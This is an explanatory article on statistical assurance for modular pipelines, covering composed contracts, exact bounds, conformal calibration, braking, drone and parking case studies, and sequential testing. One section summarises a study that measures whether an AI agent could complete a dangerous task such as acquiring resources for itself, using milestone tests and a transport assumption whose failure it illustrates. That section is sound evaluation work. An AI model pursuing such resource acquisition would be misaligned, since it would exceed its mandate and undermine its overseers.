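An end-to-end test runs the whole pipeline and scores only the final result. It needs no contracts and no assumption about how the modules' failures are related, because any dependence between them affects the test results. It also counts runs that succeed despite an upstream failure, which the chain-rule product leaves out. Composing conditional contracts is worth the extra work only if it gives a better bound for the same effort, or if part of the evidence stays valid when a module changes.

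### Estimating one factor

Testers estimate each factor by scoring a module only on the runs where every upstream module succeeded. Suppose perception succeeds on n test runs, and the planner succeeds on k of those. The one-sided exact bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the success rate at which k or more successes would have a probability of exactly 5%. If the true rate were lower still, so good a result would be even rarer, so the bound exceeds the true rate at most 5% of the time. When no run fails, the bound p satisfies pⁿ = 0.05. For 300 successes in 300 runs,

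p = 0.05^(1/300) = 0.990,

which is where the earlier figure of about 300 failure-free runs for a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence comes from.

Later modules get less evidence from the same number of full runs, because each module is tested only on runs where all earlier modules succeeded. If perception succeeds on 60% of runs, testing the planner 300 times takes 500 full runs. If every module succeeds on 80% of the runs that reach it, only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of runs reach the fifth module, and testing it 300 times takes about 730 full runs.

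If two bounds each hold with 95% confidence, both hold together with at least 90% confidence, because the chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances of failing, whether or not the tests are independent. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) also uses this rule.

### Why composing the same runs gains nothing

Suppose perception succeeds on 950 of 1,000 full runs, and the planner succeeds on 900 of those 950. Multiplying the two estimated factors gives

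950/1000 × 900/950 = 900/1000 = 0.90.

The 950 cancels, as in the chain rule, and the same happens with any number of modules. So the product always equals the figure testers would get by counting fully successful runs directly.

Composing conditional contracts usually gives a worse lower bound than testing the whole pipeline. With 900 successes in 1,000 runs, the direct 95% bound is 0.883. With two factors, each needs a 97.5% bound to keep the overall confidence at 95%. Those bounds are 0.935 and 0.931, and their product is 0.870. If a pipeline of ten modules passes 300 full runs without a failure, the direct bound is 0.990, but ten separate 99.5% bounds multiply to 0.838.

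This loss comes from assuming that every module has its worst plausible success rate at the same time. A joint calculation avoids it. Suppose the ten modules have true conditional success rates p1 to p10, and each gets 300 independent tests of its own. The probability that every test succeeds is (p1 × ... × p10)³⁰⁰. If the product were below 0.990, the probability of seeing no failures would be below 5%, so the bound for the pipeline is again 0.990. Separate tests can match the end-to-end test here, but they don't beat it. If nine modules had passed 10,000 tests each and the tenth only 300, the bound would still be 0.990, because all the undetected failures could be in the tenth.

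### Evidence that full runs don't provide

Composing contracts can work better than testing the whole pipeline when the factors come from different sources. A proof that the controller always carries out a valid plan sets the controller's factor to 1 without any test runs. A sensor maker may have tested a part far more often than the car company could. If the company replaces only the planner, the old test results for perception can remain useful.

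Testers can also spend more effort on a weak module. Suppose perception succeeds on about 90% of runs, the planner succeeds on 99.9% of those, and a full run costs as much as ten tests of perception alone. With 1,000 full runs, the standard error of the estimated joint success rate (the typical size of its random error) is 0.95 percentage points. For the same money, they could do 500 full runs and 5,000 extra perception tests. They would then estimate perception's success rate from 5,500 results and the planner's conditional rate from about 450, and the standard error of the joint rate would fall to 0.43 points.

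This calculation assumes that the extra tests contain the same mix of roads and weather as the full runs. Every other kind of separate evidence depends on a similar assumption. A proof may assume a smaller distance error than perception guarantees, and a supplier may have tested on different roads. An old planner result may be too high for a new perception module. In the fog example, the upgraded module passed on more of the foggy runs that the planner handles badly.

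Separate results can also share a hidden source of error. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* counts two sources of evidence that share labels as one witness. For example, if a faulty survey instrument supplied the reference distances for both the perception and planner tests, the second result would not confirm the first.

### Forty tests instead of 61,000 runs

Composition has a much larger advantage when engineers want to show that a system will almost never complete a chain of steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could carry out a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself. Evaluators divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one.

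In one of their examples, the agent fails all ten tries at each of four milestones. If p is its success rate at every milestone, the probability of this record is (1 − p)⁴⁰. At 97.5% confidence, p is therefore at most 8.8%, and the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is at most

0.088⁴ = 0.00006.

Equal rates are the worst case here, so the bound also holds if the milestones differ in difficulty. An end-to-end test would need about 61,000 full runs without a success to support the same claim. The gain comes from multiplying small numbers. A pipeline that has to work doesn't get this gain, because its factors are close to 1 and multiplying them can only lower the bound.

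The bound rises when the agent can try again. An attempt here means one try at one milestone. Based on the forty failures, the chance of completing the task is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

The method depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, that the agent's success rate at a milestone in real use never exceeds its rate from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. The tests don't check this, and a shared cause can break it. Suppose the agent passes every milestone in the 10% of campaigns where some hidden condition holds, and none in the rest. Testing two milestones from fresh starts would give a 10% success rate for each, and multiplying these gives 1% for both, but the agent would complete the task in 10% of campaigns.

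### Proofs and simulations for a braking system

ScenicProver, the verification tool by Vin and colleagues, combines three kinds of evidence. A simulation test gives a one-sided exact bound. A proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, gives a probability of 1. Users can also assume a contract, such as one guaranteed by a manufacturer. The tool combines the bounds for two modules with the p1 + p2 − 1 rule for implication contracts. It also multiplies their confidence levels, which requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent.

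The weak merge, mentioned earlier, combines contracts for different conditions, weighting each by how often its conditions occur. The tool implements it for when a proof guarantees success under one set of conditions. It draws random cases, counts those covered by the proof as successes without simulating them, and uses the whole simulation budget on the rest.

In the braking study, perception has to report the distance to within 0.1 metres. The makers' guarantees for the radar and the laser sensor cover about 35% of cases. In those cases, a proof about the median of the three sensor readings shows that perception must succeed. The researchers proved the contract for the control system and assumed that full braking slows the car as intended with probability 0.99. They then ran two analyses, each with eight hours of simulation.

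| | Without sensor guarantees | With sensor guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases scored | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Cases credited without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
| Failures | 220 | 197 |
| Estimated perception success rate | 93.88% | 96.43% |
| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound for the system | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row subtracts one percentage point for the braking assumption and has 99.8% confidence. Vin and colleagues describe the first analysis as testing the whole system, but it also tests perception alone and adds the assumed braking contract, so the study compares two composed arguments.

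The published counts also conflict with each other. Both analyses estimate the same success rate, so crediting proved cases should make the estimate more precise without changing it much. But the estimate rose by 2.55 points, while the gap between the estimate and the bound shrank by only 0.49. If the credited cases never fail, the second analysis implies that perception fails in 3.6% of all cases. The first analysis found 6.1%, and chance cannot plausibly explain a difference that large. Either the assumed sensor guarantees don't hold in the simulator, or the two sets of simulations differed in some other way. If the first set is representative, the composed bound of 95.59% is higher than the true success rate, so most of the reported gain may be an error.

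### A drone that passed every simulation

The second case study gives a cleaner comparison. A simulated drone flying along a wall in wind has to stay at least a metre from the wall and the floor, and move closer whenever it is too far away. About 53% of the cases lie within the rated conditions of its sensors and motors, where assumed contracts and Lean proofs together imply that it succeeds.

With eight hours of simulation, whole-system testing produced 1,752 successes and no failures. The composed analysis produced 1,738 successes outside the rated conditions, again without a failure, and credited another 1,980 cases. At 99.9% confidence, the lower bounds are

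0.001^(1/1752) = 0.9961 and 0.001^(1/3718) = 0.9981.

The composed analysis roughly halves the largest failure rate consistent with the tests, from 0.39% to 0.19%. If evidence other than testing covers a share s of cases, a given number of simulation runs has the effect of 1/(1 − s) times as many. For s = 0.53, the factor is 2.1.

The result depends heavily on the assumed contracts. If the drone failed in more than 0.36% of cases within its rated conditions, those failures alone would push its overall failure rate above 0.19%. Whole-system testing could reveal such failures, but the composed analysis never simulates cases within the rated conditions.

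The "equal budget" also includes only simulation time, not the time spent writing proofs. The researchers spent significant time writing the braking system's proofs by hand, while the AI tool Claude Code wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks the proofs, so having an AI write them requires no extra trust, but an engineer still has to judge whether the contract and its assumptions describe the real system.

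### Calibrating the joint event

Pipelines often pass on an uncertainty range with an estimate. *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* (2026) finds, in a robot pipeline that predicts the movement of obstacles, that modules with individually accurate ranges can form a system that is overconfident or too cautious. For example, if two modules each add a position error with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the total error has a standard deviation of 1.41 metres when the errors are independent, 2 metres when they are always equal and zero when they always cancel.

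Several recent methods calibrate the whole pipeline with conformal prediction instead of combining separate ranges. Geng and colleagues used conformal prediction to limit perception errors. The technique sorts the error scores from n calibration runs and takes the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit for a new run. If the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every ordering of the runs is equally likely, its score stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − α.

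*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) applies this to text pipelines with several stages. One stage finds names in a sentence, the next links each name to a database entry, and the third assigns a type such as "person". Each stage gets a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more uncertainty. The method records the largest of the three scores for every calibration sentence and computes one limit from these maximums. All three scores are within the limit exactly when the largest is, so the ordinary conformal guarantee covers all the stages at once, however their scores are related.

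With a target of 90%, the new method kept all three stages within the limit on 96.4% of test sentences. When Kotte set a separate limit for each stage, the figure was 93.4% using the union bound and 86.5% using a 90% target for each stage. With an overall target of 80%, the new method reached 76.6%, below its guarantee, while the union bound reached 88.7%.

This shortfall suggests that the calibration and test sentences were not exchangeable, and a check in the paper's appendix supports that. For the first stage alone, a limit set at 95% covered 90.6% of the actual test sentences. After Kotte shuffled the calibration and test sentences together, it covered 95.0% on average. The separate limits therefore failed partly because of this mismatch, which would have caused a shortfall in a single-stage system too.

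The scores defined in the appendix measure each model's confidence in its own prediction, without using the correct answer. A sentence therefore counts as covered if all three models are confident enough, even if one of them is wrong, and the experiment's 96.4% is the rate at which the pipeline would accept its own output. Certifying correctness would require scores that use the true name, database entry and type, and the method's theorem allows such scores.

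### One limit for a whole parking manoeuvre

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a pipeline that parks vehicles using images from above. A world model uses compressed descriptions of the images to predict how the scene will change after each action. A second model turns these predictions into vehicle positions. Errors in the first model affect the second, and errors accumulate the further ahead the pipeline predicts.

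The method scores each of 1,000 held-out trajectories by its largest position or angle error at any time, after scaling the errors to make them comparable. For a 95% guarantee, it takes the 951st smallest score. This defines a tube around the predicted path, and the true path should stay inside it over the whole manoeuvre. A safety check, or shield, accepts an action only if every position in the tube is safe and the vehicle could still stop safely afterwards.

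The researchers ran 96 trials each with a car, a tractor with a trailer, and a car in a photorealistic scene.

| | Car | Tractor and trailer | Photorealistic car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |
| Shield without the tube | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| No shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |

The figures are the shares of trials that ended in successful parking. None of the 288 trials with the full method was unsafe. Some trials in the first two settings were unsafe without the tube, and 34.4% of the tractor-trailer trials were unsafe without the shield.

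The formal guarantee covers less than these trials did. It applies to one plan carried out without changes, whereas the vehicle replans every 0.2 seconds, and it leaves out errors in detecting obstacles. The calibration trajectories follow recorded actions, but in use the planner compares hundreds of candidates and picks one that looks good, which may favour plans for which the world model is too optimistic. Kim and colleagues state that the guarantee holds for the selected plan only if that plan is exchangeable with the calibration data. The method therefore still faces the problem of shifted inputs, even though it calibrates the whole pipeline.

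Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, combine a calibrated upstream module with a proof about the downstream one. They score each complete run by its largest position-estimate error and use the scores to set an error limit. They then build a controller that keeps the system safe for every error within that limit, including errors that grow between measurements. The error stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − α, and the controller's pointwise factor in the chain rule is 1, so the system is safe with probability at least 1 − α.

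This composition avoids the usual mismatch because the proof covers every admissible error. But as with Geng and colleagues' limits, the calibration runs must come from the same closed loop as later runs. Here the error limit affects how cautiously the controller acts, so engineers who change the limit may need to recalibrate.

### Finding out which stage is responsible

A single limit for the whole pipeline doesn't show which module causes the errors. In a two-stage pipeline, the first model predicts an intermediate value, and the second uses it to predict the final value. *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2026) splits the error of such a pipeline into two parts. The downstream part, R₂, is the final error when the second model receives the true intermediate value. The upstream part, ΔR₁, is how much the size of the final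 error changes when the second model receives the first model's prediction instead.

Suppose the final prediction is off by 0.5 metres with the true input and by 1.2 metres with the predicted one. Then R₂ = 0.5 and ΔR₁ = 0.7, which add up to the total error. If the predicted input instead reduced the final error to 0.1 metres, ΔR₁ would be 0.4 and the sum would be 0.9, much larger than the total error. The sum is never smaller than the total error, so limits on R₂ and ΔR₁ add up to a valid limit on the total error.

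If the limit on the upstream part fails with probability at most c and the limit on the downstream part fails with probability at most d, the final value lies within the combined range with probability at least 1 − c − d. This holds however the two parts depend on each other. Testing the second model on true intermediate values is safe here because ΔR₁ separately accounts for the effect of upstream errors on the same data.

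Adding two limits often makes the range too wide. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply each limit by a weight between 0 and 1 and use another calibration set to test which pairs of weights still give enough coverage. If no pair passes, the method gives no range, which can mean that a model needs retraining.

A version of the method that updates over time was tested on forecasts of US used-car prices. The first model predicts supply-chain indicators six months ahead, and the second predicts prices from them. The method kept up with the sharp price rise that began in 2020 better than three existing adaptive methods, but its ranges were wider on average, at 19.0 compared with 15.7 to 18.5 for the others. It had little advantage in tests where a shift affected the entire pipeline.

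### What to redo when a module changes

The split into two parts also helps when engineers replace the upstream model. R₂ doesn't depend on that model, so its limit remains valid. The engineers only have to run the new model on stored data, recalculate ΔR₁, and recalibrate the weights if they use them. The other methods differ in how much evidence remains valid after an upgrade.

| Method | What it guarantees | Why it may be too cautious | What to redo after a change |
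|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end test | The final result succeeds | Limited number of runs | All runs |
| Product of average contracts | Every module succeeds | Separate confidence bounds; recoveries don't count | The changed module and everything downstream |
| Vin and colleagues | The system contract holds, given the assumptions | Union bound | Every contract whose module or inputs changed |
| Kotte | Every stage's score stays within one limit | One limit for unlike stages | The whole calibration |
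| Zhang and colleagues, without weights | The final value lies in the range | The two parts may offset each other | Upstream change: ΔR₁. Downstream change: both parts |
| Kim and colleagues | The true path stays inside the tube | The largest error sets the width | The whole calibration |

In a control loop, the second and third rows can require more work, because a new planner also changes the images that perception receives. Pointwise contracts and proofs are the main exceptions. Assuring a system again after one module changes is an open research problem, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. The paper also warns against combining proofs, test results and field observations into a single confidence score.

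If the user states that all the agents ran together on the same missions, the software of *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* bounds the joint success rate directly. Otherwise, it calculates the certified floor described earlier, which is still valid if the agents did run together but is usually lower than necessary. If the user wrongly states that they ran together, the direct bound may be false, and no one could detect the mistake from the data. Both bounds need new data after an upgrade.

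A team collecting new end-to-end results after each upgrade may want to stop as soon as the measured success rate looks good. An ordinary exact bound is invalid under this rule because the team could stop during a lucky streak. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* instead uses a running score that starts at 1. To show that a pipeline succeeds on more than 90% of missions, the team could multiply the score by 1.1 after each success and by 0.1 after each failure. If the chance of success never exceeds 90%, whatever the earlier results, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore check the score after every mission and stop when it reaches 20.

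With these multipliers, 32 successes in a row are enough, compared with 29 for a test whose length the team fixes in advance. A single failure divides the running product by ten, and it takes about 24 more successes to recover. Gentler multipliers of 1.05 and 0.55 reduce the effect of a failure, but a flawless pipeline needs 62 successes.
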